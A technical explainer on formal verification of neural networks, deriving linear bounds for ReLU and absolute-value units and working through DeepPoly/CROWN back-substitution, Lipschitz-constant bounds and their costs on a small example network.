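The three inequalities come from Ehlers. They require an interval for every neuron, which he first computed by interval arithmetic. He then tightened the intervals by solving two linear programs per neuron, one to minimize its value and one to maximize it, with the triangles of all the unfixed ReLUs as constraints. Tighter intervals give smaller triangles, so repeating the process can tighten the intervals further. He also included the constraints that a violating input would have to satisfy. This makes the intervals tighter, but they then hold only for inputs that satisfy those constraints.

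Solving so many linear programs is slow. Later in 2017, Wong and Kolter used the same triangle, which they credited to Ehlers, but wanted bounds they could compute quickly enough to use at every training step. They turned to the dual, a second linear program whose unknowns are weights on the first program's constraints. Adding the constraints with nonnegative weights proves a bound on the output, just as adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x proves 2y ≥ x. Any permitted weights prove a valid bound, and the best weights prove the first program's exact minimum, so a verifier can stop at any permitted weights and still have a sound result.

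Wong and Kolter showed that suitable weights can be calculated in a single backward pass through the network, much like backpropagation. The pass carries a coefficient for each neuron, starting from the output. An active ReLU leaves the coefficient unchanged, and an inactive one sets it to 0. At an unfixed ReLU, the coefficient's sign determines whether the bound needs an upper or a lower line. If it needs the upper line, the pass multiplies the coefficient by the chord's slope, u/(u − l), and adds the chord's constant term to the bound. If it needs a lower line, the weight can be split between y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 in any proportion. Putting a share α on y ≥ x and the rest on y ≥ 0 gives y ≥ αx, so the pass multiplies the coefficient by the lower line's slope, α, which is the free parameter in the dual.

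They did not search for the best α but fixed it at u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the chord. Even so, the bounds were fairly tight on networks trained to make them tight. For a digit classifier trained this way, they proved that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 5.82% of test images. The strongest attack they tried caused errors on 4.11%, so the true figure is somewhere between the two. On the same kind of network with ordinary training, the proven limit was 100%, which is no guarantee at all. (The attack caused errors on 81.68% of images, so most of that network's failures were real.)

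Xu, Shi and colleagues report in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that many other groups independently discovered similar algorithms, some through the dual and some by propagating lines directly. Salman and colleagues brought these methods into one framework. It follows, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast and Complete*, that propagation with the best possible α for every neuron gives the same output bound as the triangle's linear program, provided that both use the same intervals. Keeping only one lower line per neuron therefore doesn't loosen the output bound if the method finds the best slopes.

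## Linear bounds for an absolute-value unit

The two unfixed neurons in the example network's first layer, a₂ and a₃, are absolute-value units, so the verifier needs an upper and a lower line for |x| too. The derivation is similar to the one for ReLU, because |x| is also convex and bends at (0, 0). As before, l < 0 < u.

### The chord and the lower lines

The graph of |x| falls from (l, −l) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The chord joins the two ends. Its height changes by u + l over a distance of u − l, which gives the bound

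|x| ≤ ((u + l)x − 2lu)/(u − l).

By the same convexity argument as for ReLU, this line is sound and every other sound upper line lies on or above it. The gap between the chord and |x| is largest at x = 0, where it equals −2lu/(u − l).

The lower lines again have the form αx, but α has a wider range:

- For positive x, αx must not exceed x, which means that α is at most 1.
- For negative x, αx must not exceed −x, which means that α is at least −1.

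The extremes α = −1 and α = 1 give the phase lines −x and x, and α = 0 gives the constant 0, which is exact only at x = 0. A verifier again loses no tightness by considering only the lines αx with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Any sound lower line with a slope above 1 lies on or below x throughout the interval, and any with a slope below −1 lies on or below −x.

On [−1, 1.5], for example, the chord of |x| has slope 0.5/2.5 = 1/5 and equation y = x/5 + 6/5. It meets |x| at both endpoints, and its largest error is 1.2.

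The chord and the two phase lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, −l), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The phase lines meet at a right angle, and the sides along them have lengths −l√2 and u√2, so the area is −lu. For example, the area is 1.5 on [−1, 1.5].

SCIP, a general-purpose optimization solver, also uses this chord as the upper line for absolute values (Vigerske and Mueller, *expr_abs.c*). Its lower line is −x or x, depending on the sign of x at the point the solver is currently examining. To avoid numerical problems, the code returns no upper line when l and −u are almost equal but not identical, because u + l is then a tiny difference between two rounded numbers.

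### The flat upper line

Some verifiers use a simpler upper bound, the constant max(−l, u). Shmuel and Katz give this bound for Abs, although they print it as max(l, u). The minus sign is needed because on [−3, 1] the printed version would be 1, which is less than |−3| = 3.

The flat line touches the graph at the endpoint farther from 0 and is too high by |u + l| at the other endpoint. The chord has slope (u + l)/(u − l), which is 0 only when l = −u, so the two lines coincide only on symmetric intervals. On [−1, 1.5], the largest error is 1.5 for the flat line and 1.2 for the chord. On [−1, 7], it is 7 for the flat line and 1.75 for the chord. As with ReLU, only the chord approaches the exact line x as l approaches 0.

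On the full square of the example network, the choice makes no difference because the intervals of a₂ and a₃, [−5, 5] and [−1, 1], are symmetric, so the chords are the constants 5 and 1. But if the verifier splits the square in half, then on the half where v₁ is between 0 and 1, a₂ = 2v₁ − 3v₂ ranges over [−3, 5] and its chord is a₂/4 + 15/4.

The chord gives a tighter upper bound on c₁ = A₁ + A₂ − A₃. A₁ is exactly v₁ + 1. With the flat line, A₂ is at most 5 and the best bound on c₁ is 7. With the chord, A₂ is at most v₁/2 − 3v₂/4 + 15/4. If the verifier uses −3v₂/4 as the lower line for A₃, the v₂ terms cancel and c₁ is at most 1.5v₁ + 4.75, which is at most 6.25. The true maximum is 6, at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, so the chord reduces the error in the bound from 1 to 0.25.

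### Absolute values written as ReLUs

The whole relaxation also follows from the one for ReLU, through the identity

|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

Doubling a bound on ReLU(x) and subtracting x gives a bound on |x|. The lower line αx for ReLU becomes (2α − 1)x, whose slope goes from −1 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. The ReLU's chord becomes (2u(x − l) − (u − l)x)/(u − l), which simplifies to the chord above. The gap between each line and the function doubles, because subtracting x from both doesn't change it.

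| | ReLU | Abs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower line, with α in [0, 1] | αx | (2α − 1)x |
| Chord | u(x − l)/(u − l) | ((u + l)x − 2lu)/(u − l) |
| Chord's largest error | −lu/(u − l) | −2lu/(u − l) |
| Area of the triangle | −lu/2 | −lu |

Because |x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x, a tool that supports only ReLUs can handle Abs units without losing precision, provided it keeps x as a formula. An Abs unit's relaxation error is twice a ReLU's, but this is no disadvantage, since the weight of 2 in the identity also doubles the ReLU's error.

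The identity does require the network to pass x around the activation function to the next layer. An ordinary feed-forward network has no such connection, so there the other identity is more convenient:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The second ReLU has input −x in [−u, −l] and chord l(x − u)/(u − l). Adding the first ReLU's chord gives ((u + l)x − 2lu)/(u − l), as before. The lower lines αx and −βx, with α and β in [0, 1], add up to (α − β)x, whose slope can again be anything in [−1, 1].

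Writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the same linear bounds but leaves two unfixed neurons instead of one. They have opposite phases except at x = 0, where either phase gives the same output. A verifier that splits the two neurons independently could consider four combinations for each Abs unit, although only two matter. For ten units, that is about a million combinations instead of 1,024. Propagating bounds after each split can rule out the extra combinations, because once the verifier assumes x ≥ 0, the input of the second ReLU is at most 0 and its phase is fixed.

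Both identities suffer from the dependency problem in plain interval arithmetic because x occurs twice in each. On [−1, 1.5], applying the absolute value directly gives the exact range [0, 1.5]. The sum of two ReLUs gives [0, 1.5] + [0, 1] = [0, 2.5], and 2·ReLU(x) − x gives [0, 3] − [−1, 1.5] = [−1.5, 4].

### Where absolute values occur

Absolute values are much rarer than ReLUs as hidden units, but they also appear in the properties people want to verify, such as a limit on how far an output may deviate from a reference value, |y − y₀| ≤ δ. A limit on a single deviation needs no Abs unit, because it is equivalent to two linear conditions, one for each sign. A limit on the sum of k deviations is equivalent to 2^k such conditions, one for each combination of signs, so it is usually better to give each deviation its own Abs unit.

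A sum of absolute values, or 1-norm, can occur in the search for a controller with a proof of stability. The proof is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. The number is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step the controller takes. Candidate functions often combine a neural network with a 1-norm of the distance from the target, which helps keep the function positive away from it. Proving that the function falls requires a lower bound on its current value minus its next value, so the verifier uses lower lines for the absolute values at the current state and chords for those at the next state.

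The chord is most useful when a formula contains several absolute values that depend on the same inputs, because the terms in x can cancel, as they did in the bound on c₁. For a single absolute value, the chord gives no better bound than the flat line, since both have a maximum of max(−l, u) over [l, u].

### Bounding local Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a network with one output has the constant L, changing every input by at most ε changes the output by at most Lε. A local Lipschitz constant only has to hold in a given region. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) explains how it gives a robustness guarantee. If one class leads another by a score of g, and L is a local constant for the difference between the two scores, then no change smaller than g/L within the region can reverse their order. Proving a smaller L therefore certifies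 a larger region.

For changes measured this way, the best possible L is the maximum over the region of |J₁| + … + |J_d|, where Jᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to input i. At the corner of a ReLU, where the derivative is undefined, the calculation allows any value between 0 and 1. Both methods below first prove an interval for each derivative and then bound the sum. RecurJac uses the flat line, replacing each |Jᵢ| with the larger absolute value of its two bounds. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the chord instead. It treats the calculation of the derivatives as an extension of the network, with the absolute values at the end, and propagates linear bounds through it.

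The function 1.5v₁ − v₂ + 2.5·ReLU(v₂ − v₁) shows the difference between flat lines and chords. Its derivatives J₁ and J₂ are 1.5 and −1 when the ReLU is inactive, and −1 and 1.5 when it is active, so each has the interval [−1, 1.5]. Bounding each absolute value by a flat line gives L = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, because the flat lines allow both derivatives to be 1.5 at once, which never happens. The chords give (J₁ + J₂)/5 + 12/5. Since J₁ + J₂ is 0.5 in both phases, this equals 2.5, the exact constant.

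(A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives the chord's slope on [−1, 1.5] as 1/3. The formula in the same paper gives 1/5, and 1/3 would be the slope on [−1, 2].)

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on image classifiers, averaging over the first 100 test images of each dataset. Lower values are better, and neither method splits the problem into cases here:

| Dataset and network | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
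| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,091.31 | 688.15 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 12,514.55 | 5,473.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 714,189 | 25,096 |

For the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, they reproduced RecurJac's relaxation in their own program because the original could not handle networks that large. Their method took 4.95 seconds on the small MNIST network, compared with 0.22 for RecurJac, but 8.21 seconds on the convolutional MNIST network, compared with 115.43. Spending up to a minute splitting into cases lowered their first figure from 688.15 to 397.25 but barely changed the second.

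The chord accounts for only part of these gains, and no experiment measures how much. It is used only at the last step, when the derivatives are added up, whereas the other main change affects every layer. At an unfixed ReLU, the calculation multiplies a derivative J by a number between 0 and 1, so the product can be anything between 0 and J. When the sign of J is unknown, RecurJac replaces the product with an interval. Shi and colleagues instead keep J in the formula, bounding the product from above with the ReLU chord for max(J, 0) and from below with the mirror image for min(J, 0).

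One of their experiments does show that the second change helps without the first. They took a network that predicts whether a person has a high income and tried to prove that its confidence rises with the person's age. This requires only the sign of one derivative, so it involves no absolute values. Their method succeeded for 40 of 100 people, compared with 32 for RecurJac.

### When the flat line gives a better bound

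The chord is never above the flat line while x stays within [l, u]. But the relaxed formula that replaces x during propagation may allow values outside [l, u]. These values don't affect the flat line, which is constant, but the chord continues to rise or fall outside the interval.

After substitution back to the inputs, the chord's upper bound can exceed the maximum of |x| over its interval only if an earlier layer has at least one unfixed neuron. This cannot happen in the first layer, where x is an exact linear formula in the inputs. For an example in a later layer, let the input v range over [−1, 1], let r = ReLU(v), and let the Abs unit's pre-activation be x = 1.5 − 2.5r. Since r lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives x the exact range [−1, 1.5]. The chord is x/5 + 6/5 = 1.5 − 0.5r, so the verifier needs a lower line for r to bound it from above. If it uses the line v, the bound becomes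 1.5 − 0.5v, which reaches 2 at v = −1, because replacing r with v there gives x = 4, far outside its interval. If it uses the flat line 0 instead, the bound is 1.5, the true maximum.

In this example, the earlier neuron's slope causes the problem. With the lower line 0 for r, the chord also gives 1.5. But better slopes do not always solve the problem. Suppose instead that x = 5·ReLU(v) − 10·ReLU(v − 0.5) − 1. As v increases from −1 to 1, x stays at −1 until v = 0, climbs to 1.5 at v = 0.5, and falls back to −1. A verifier that has found this exact range, perhaps by splitting into cases, gets 1.5 from the flat line. The chord becomes ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 0.5) + 1. Bounding the first ReLU above by (v + 1)/2 and the second below by (v − 0.5)/4 gives 1.75, the smallest upper bound that any choice of slope allows.

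The flat line can therefore help when the interval [l, u] is tighter than the relaxation through which the verifier evaluates the chord. A linear program that uses the triangles of all earlier neurons and also supplied l and u keeps x within [l, u], so the chord is at least as good. In practice, verifiers often keep the tightest bounds from several methods, so the exception probably isn't rare. It is easy to handle, since a linear program can include both upper lines, and a propagation method can calculate the bound with each and keep the lower result, though this takes a second pass.

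On a small two-layer network trained on synthetic data, the newer method used tighter relaxations than RecurJac but gave a looser Lipschitz bound. Its bound was 16.00 without splitting, compared with 15.45 for RecurJac and an exact value of 15.42. The comparison doesn't show which relaxation caused this.

### Other activation functions

The triangle construction extends to any activation function made of straight pieces. In *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) collect the endpoints of every piece within [l, u] and take their convex hull. They prove that this hull is the smallest convex region containing the graph. For n pieces, the hull needs at most 2n inequalities. For Abs, the endpoints are the three corners of the triangle.

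Antal and colleagues give the chord for the leaky ReLU, a parametric ReLU with a fixed slope a, as ((u − al)x + (a − 1)lu)/(u − l). Setting a = 0 gives the ReLU chord and a = −1 gives the Abs chord, although they consider only values of a from 0 up to 1.

The input may also lack an upper or lower bound. For Abs, if x is at least l with no upper bound, the chord's slope approaches 1 and the line becomes x − 2l. This line is a sound upper bound for every x ≥ l, but no constant is. If x is unbounded in both directions, |x| has no linear upper bound.

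For activation functions that are not convex, the verifier can choose both the upper and lower lines. The hard tanh, for instance, clips x to [−1, 1]. On the input interval [−2, 3], the convex hull of its graph has two upper edges, with slopes 2/3 and 0, and two lower edges, with slopes 0 and 1/2. ReLU and Abs are convex, so their only upper edge is the chord, and only their lower line has an adjustable slope.

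Curved activation functions have no finite list of corners. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) start from the slope instead. For any slope m, they take the line mx and shift it up just far enough to clear the function f, which gives the upper line mx + b with

b = max (f(x) − mx), taken over all x in [l, u].

A lower line uses the minimum instead of the maximum. Every slope m gives a sound line, so an optimizer can adjust m without a new soundness proof at each step.

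Applying this to Abs recovers all the lines derived above. For the upper line, the maximum of |x| − mx occurs at an endpoint, so b is the larger of −l(1 + m) and u(1 − m). The slope m = 0 gives the flat line, and m = (u + l)/(u − l) makes the two expressions equal and gives the chord. For the lower line, b is the minimum of |x| − mx, which is 0 when m is between −1 and 1, giving αx. For other slopes the minimum is negative, and the resulting lines are sound but useless.

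Kern and colleagues exclude such slopes by allowing only those between the smallest and largest slopes of the hull's edges. They show that a line outside this range is never better anywhere in [l, u]. For the upper side of Abs, that leaves only the chord. (The comparison doesn't extend beyond [l, u], so it doesn't contradict the examples in which the flat line was better.)

The maximum is easy to calculate for functions such as the sigmoid, where a formula gives the points at which f has slope m. For others, such as GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU used in many language models), the method first encloses the function between two piecewise-linear functions and then shifts lines against those. It builds this enclosure once, before the optimization starts.

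Kern and colleagues compared their method with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimizes its slopes, on 100 images per network. On an MNIST classifier with GELU activations, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation, their method proved 75 images robust and α-CROWN proved 70. For LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x), which looks like |x| with a rounded corner, their method proved 86 images robust, compared with 9 for α-CROWN and 11 for the best earlier method that supports the function. An attack found no counterexample for 95 of the images, so at most 9 more could be proved robust. Their optimization took about 6,900 seconds in total, roughly twice as long as α-CROWN's. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same activation function, none of the methods proved any image robust, even though the attack failed on 56.

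## Carrying the bounds through a whole network

The lines derived so far bound a neuron's output in terms of its own pre-activation. To prove a property of the network, a verifier has to turn them into a bound on the network's output in terms of its inputs. The standard algorithms for this are DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues developed in program analysis, and CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues developed in machine learning. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the two as mathematically identical, and LeCates and Wu (2026) treat the names as interchangeable in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

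### The algorithm

A neuron's relaxation depends on its interval, and its interval depends on the relaxations of earlier neurons. The algorithm therefore works through the layers in order:

1. Find an interval for each pre-activation in the first hidden layer. These pre-activations are linear formulas in the inputs, so over a box their intervals are exact.
2. Use the intervals to choose a lower and an upper line for each neuron in the layer.
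3. Write each pre-activation in the next layer as a weighted sum of this layer's post-activations. Replace each post-activation with one of its lines, then replace the pre-activations in those lines with their own weighted sums, and continue until only the inputs remain. This is back-substitution. It takes one pass for a lower bound and another for an upper bound.
4. Concretize the two formulas by taking the minimum of the lower one and the maximum of the upper one over the input region. The results are the new neuron's interval.
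5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later layer, ending with the output.

Step 3 could stop at the previous layer and use its intervals, but the bounds would usually be looser. Singh and colleagues show this with a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Each ReLU lies in [0, 2], so intervals alone give an upper bound of 4. The chords bound the ReLUs above by (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. x₂ cancels in their sum, leaving x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2.

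The same applies to comparisons between outputs. In the full version of that network, the first output has the interval [1, 5.5] and the second has [0, 2], so subtracting the intervals shows only that the first minus the second is at least −1. Singh and colleagues add the difference to the network as an extra neuron and back-substitute from that neuron. This gives a lower bound of 1, so the first output is always larger.

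### The sign rule

At each neuron, the algorithm replaces the post-activation with one of its two bounding lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line if the post-activation's coefficient is positive and the upper line if the coefficient is negative. For an upper bound, it does the reverse.

The rule holds because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If R is at most 5, then −3R is at least −15, so a lower bound on −3R requires an upper bound on R. Using the other line would be unsound. The slope of a neuron's lower line can therefore affect the upper bound on the output when the neuron's coefficient is negative in that pass.

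*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) relates back-substitution to Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable from a system of linear inequalities by combining the variable's lower bounds with its upper bounds. Back-substitution removes the hidden neurons in the same way, one layer at a time.

The sign of a neuron's total coefficient determines which line back-substitution uses for it. Suppose R = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and two later neurons with fixed phases compute P = R + 1 and Q = R. Back-substituting from P − Q cancels R before the algorithm chooses a line for it, so the result is exactly 1. An alternative carries linear formulas in the inputs forward from layer to layer; Xu and colleagues call this forward mode in their work on automatic perturbation analysis. Forward mode would already have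 bounded P below by 1 and Q above by (x + 1)/2, so its lower bound on P − Q would be 1 − (x + 1)/2, which falls to 0 at x = 1.

In networks with skip connections, a layer can feed several later layers, each of which contributes coefficients for the earlier layer's neurons. Xu and colleagues, as well as LeCates and Wu, therefore process a layer only after every later layer that uses it, so that all its coefficients have been added up.

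### The example network

Shmuel and Katz run DeepPoly on their example network over the full square, but they define its second ReLU inconsistently. The bounds in their appendix match the formula c₂ = 2 − A₁ + A₂ − 5A₃, which from here on replaces the earlier c₂ = A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + 2. Both formulas give 0.2 at the sample input (0.4, −0.6), so the output there is still 22.1. The rest of the network stays the same: A₁ = |v₁ + 1|, A₂ = |2v₁ − 3v₂|, A₃ = |v₂|, c₁ = A₁ + A₂ − A₃ and y = 26.1 − C₁ − 3C₂.

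In the first layer, A₁ has a fixed phase and equals v₁ + 1. The other two units have symmetric intervals, so their chords are constants. Shmuel and Katz use 0 as the lower line for both.

Back-substitution then gives the second layer's intervals. For the lower bound on c₁, A₂ takes its lower line, 0, and A₃ takes its upper line, 1, because its coefficient is negative. This leaves (v₁ + 1) + 0 − 1 = v₁, which is at least −1. The upper bound is (v₁ + 1) + 5 − 0 = v₁ + 6, which is at most 7. For c₂, the lower bound is 2 − (v₁ + 1) + 0 − 5 = −v₁ − 4, which is at least −5, and the upper bound is 2 − (v₁ + 1) + 5 − 0 = 6 − v₁, which is at most 7. (Plain interval arithmetic gives the same two intervals, because the lines for A₂ and A₃ are constants and v₁ occurs only once in each formula.)

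Both ReLUs are therefore unfixed. Shmuel and Katz give each the lower line x, that is, a slope of 1:

| Neuron | Interval of its pre-activation | Lower line | Upper line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ | [0, 2] | v₁ + 1 | v₁ + 1 |
| A₂ | [−5, 5] | 0 | 5 |
| A₃ | [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| C₁ | [−1, 7] | c₁ | (7/8)(c₁ + 1) |
| C₂ | [−5, 7] | c₂ | (7/12)(c₂ + 5) |

For the lower bound on y, both C₁ and C₂ have negative coefficients and take their chords:

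y ≥ 26.1 − (7/8)(c₁ + 1) − 3 · (7/12)(c₂ + 5) = 16.475 − 0.875c₁ − 1.75c₂.

Substituting the formulas for c₁ and c₂ gives

y ≥ 0.875A₁ − 2.625A₂ + 9.625A₃ + 12.975.

Substituting v₁ + 1 for A₁, the upper line 5 for A₂, and the lower line 0 for A₃ gives y ≥ 0.875v₁ + 0.725. This lower bound has a minimum of −0.15 over the square, at v₁ = −1, so DeepPoly just fails to prove that y is positive. Later sections describe two ways to complete the proof.

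For the upper bound, C₁ and C₂ take their lower lines:

y ≤ 26.1 − c₁ − 3c₂ = 20.1 + 2A₁ − 4A₂ + 16A₃.

This time A₂ takes 0 and A₃ takes 1, so y ≤ 2v₁ + 38.1, which is at most 40.1.

### The exact range

This network is small enough to solve exactly by hand. The lines 2v₁ = 3v₂ and v₂ = 0, where A₂ and A₃ change phase, cut the square into four pieces. On each piece c₁ and c₂ are linear, so C₁ + 3C₂ is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the piece. The minimum of y must therefore be at one of nine points:

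| (v₁, v₂) | c₁ | c₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 12.1 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 16.1 |
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 16.1 |
| (1, −1) | 6 | 0 | 20.1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 22.1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −4 | 24.1 |
| (1, 2/3) | 4/3 | −10/3 | 24.77 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 26.1 |
| (−1, −2/3) | −2/3 | −4/3 | 26.1 |

The minimum of y is 12.1, so y is always positive, and DeepPoly's lower bound is 12.25 too low. The maximum is 26.1, which y reaches wherever both ReLUs output 0.

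If the formula for y in terms of A₁, A₂ and A₃ used the true absolute values instead of their lines, its minimum over the square would be 7.725, at (−1, 0). So the two ReLU chords account for 4.375 of the error, and the lines for the two absolute values add the other 7.875. The worst case combines A₂ = 5 with A₃ = 0, but no input in the square gives both, because A₂ reaches 5 only at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where A₃ is 1.

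### Why verifiers keep both kinds of bound

Plain interval arithmetic puts both C₁ and C₂ in [0, 7], so it puts y between 26.1 − 7 − 21 = −1.9 and 26.1:

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −1.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepPoly | −0.15 | 40.1 |
| Both combined | −0.15 | 26.1 |
| Exact range | 12.1 | 26.1 |

DeepPoly gives a better lower bound than interval arithmetic because it keeps track of how C₁ and C₂ depend on A₁. C₁ can be 7 only if A₁ is 2, and C₂ can be 7 only if A₁ is 0, but interval arithmetic allows both to be 7 at once.

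Interval arithmetic does better on the upper bound, which it gets exactly right because a ReLU's output is never negative. DeepPoly's upper bound of 40.1 comes from A₁ = 2, A₂ = 0 and A₃ = 1, which make c₂ equal to −5. The lower line then allows C₂ to be −5 too, which adds 15 to the output. A different slope would avoid this, as the next section explains.

Both methods are sound, so a verifier can keep the overlap of their intervals, [−0.15, 26.1]. This takes almost no extra computation, and the verifier can do it at every neuron, not only at the output. In the interval calculation, it must use 0 as the lower bound for a ReLU's output. DeepPoly's lower bounds for C₁ and C₂ are −1 and −5, for the reason given earlier, and using them would give an upper bound of 42.1.

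Back-substitution can also give looser bounds than interval arithmetic on real networks. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained to have good interval bounds, on which CROWN often gives very loose results. They traced the looseness to CROWN's choice of lower lines. They also proved that CROWN is never looser than interval arithmetic if it uses suitable lines, which for an unfixed ReLU are the chord above and the constant 0 below. Over [l, u], both lines stay between 0 and u, the same range that interval arithmetic uses, whereas the lower line x goes down to l. Their proof assumes an increasing activation function, so it does not cover absolute values.

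*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives another small example in which back-substitution improves both bounds. The network has two inputs and two layers of two ReLUs. Interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32], and CROWN with every lower line set to 0 gives about [−42, 24.3]. The exact range is about [−33, 18.9].

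### How early looseness spreads

Because wider intervals mean higher chords, a loose bound in one layer also widens the intervals in the next. The example network shows how large this effect can be. According to the table of nine points, the true ranges are [−2/3, 6] for c₁ and [−4, 4] for c₂, compared with the [−1, 7] and [−5, 7] that DeepPoly found. If the verifier knew the true ranges, the chords would be 0.9c₁ + 0.6 and (c₂ + 4)/2, and the same back-substitution would give

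y ≥ 0.6A₁ − 2.4A₂ + 8.4A₃ + 16.5.

With the same lines for A₂ and A₃ as before, this is at least 4.5. Tightening two hidden intervals by a few units raises the output bound by 4.65, which is enough to prove that y is positive.

Loose intervals also leave more neurons unfixed, as in Xiao and colleagues' counts. Suppose y were the pre-activation of another ReLU. Its true range is [12.1, 26.1], so that ReLU would always be active. But a verifier with only the interval [−0.15, 26.1] would have to relax it, and its chord would be too high by up to 0.15. With interval arithmetic alone, the interval would be [−1.9, 26.1] and the error up to 1.77. The lower bound of 4.5 would fix the phase, so the neuron would add no error. In a deep network, many neurons in each layer can be relaxed unnecessarily in this way, and each adds to the errors in the next layer.

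Some methods try to reduce these errors directly. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) expresses the imprecision from back-substitution as a formula and minimizes it, which tightens the bounds that existing verifiers produce.

### The matrix form

Verifiers carry out back-substitution with matrices. Let the row vector g contain the coefficients of one layer's post-activations in the current lower bound, and let d be the constant term. Let W and b be the layer's weights and biases. The sign rule selects a line for each neuron. Put the slopes of these lines on the diagonal of a matrix S and their constant terms in a column t. Moving back by one layer then means replacing

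d with d + gt + gSb, and g with gSW.

In the example, the lower bound on y starts with g = (−1, −3) and d = 26.1. The slopes are 7/8 and 7/12, so gS = (−0.875, −1.75). The rows of W are (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −5), so gSW = (0.875, −2.625, 9.625), the coefficients found above.

When a whole layer of neurons is bounded at once, g is a matrix with one row per neuron. The same earlier neuron may have a positive coefficient in one row and a negative one in another, so no single S works for all rows, and Zhang and colleagues multiply each entry of g by its own slope. If every neuron's lower line is parallel to its upper line, as in the earlier method Fast-Lin, a coefficient's sign affects only the constant terms, and the lower and upper bounds have the same coefficients.

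Once g multiplies the inputs themselves, concretization is a single formula. If each input may differ by at most ε from its value in x₀, the minimum of gx + d is

gx₀ − ε‖g‖₁ + d,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For the example, x₀ is the origin, ε is 1, g is (0.875, 0) and d is 0.725, which again gives −0.15. If the region is instead a ball, with a limit of ε on the Euclidean distance from x₀, the ordinary length of g replaces the sum. The minimum of 2v₁ − 3v₂ is −5 on the square, for example, but −√13, or about −3.6, on the disk of radius 1.

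The region can be discrete. Xu and colleagues concretize bounds for a text classifier when an attacker may replace up to a fixed number of words with synonyms. Each word contributes a separate term to the linear formula, so they go through the text word by word and keep the lowest total for each number of replacements made so far.

Concretization is easy for a given ε, but finding the largest ε for which a proof succeeds takes repeated attempts. Changing ε changes the hidden intervals, which changes the slopes and constant terms, so the final bound is not linear in ε. Zhang and colleagues use a binary search and rerun the whole algorithm for each value.

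### The cost

Back-substitution resembles the backpropagation that computes gradients in training, but it takes more computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) points out that backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, whereas DeepPoly back-substitutes from every layer, and hidden layers typically contain many more neurons than the last one.

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the total time as O(m²n³). Each step back through a layer multiplies two n × n matrices, using about n³ multiplications, and the k-th layer needs k − 1 such steps. A network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons therefore needs 45 matrix products for its lower bounds and another 45 for its upper bounds. Each product takes about a billion multiplications, while running the network once takes about ten million. Computing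 the bounds is still far faster than using an exact solver. Zhang and colleagues' program took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because the coefficient matrix between two layers has an entry for every pair of neurons. Lyu and colleagues report that CROWN used more than 12 gigabytes to verify a four-layer convolutional network on one small color photograph.

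Several variants save work by settling for looser bounds on the hidden neurons:

- CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), finds all the hidden intervals by interval arithmetic and back-substitutes only from the output. The cost then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. In the example network it would give the same bound of −0.15, because both methods find the same hidden intervals.
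- Lyu and colleagues go back only a fixed number of layers, then insert the linear formulas in the inputs that they have already stored for the layer they reach. With a single layer, this is a forward method.
- Singh and colleagues mention that DeepPoly can also stop early and use the stored intervals of the layer where it stops, or do the full substitution only for selected neurons.

According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, CROWN-IBP is usually tighter than interval arithmetic and looser than DeepPoly, but neither ordering is guaranteed.

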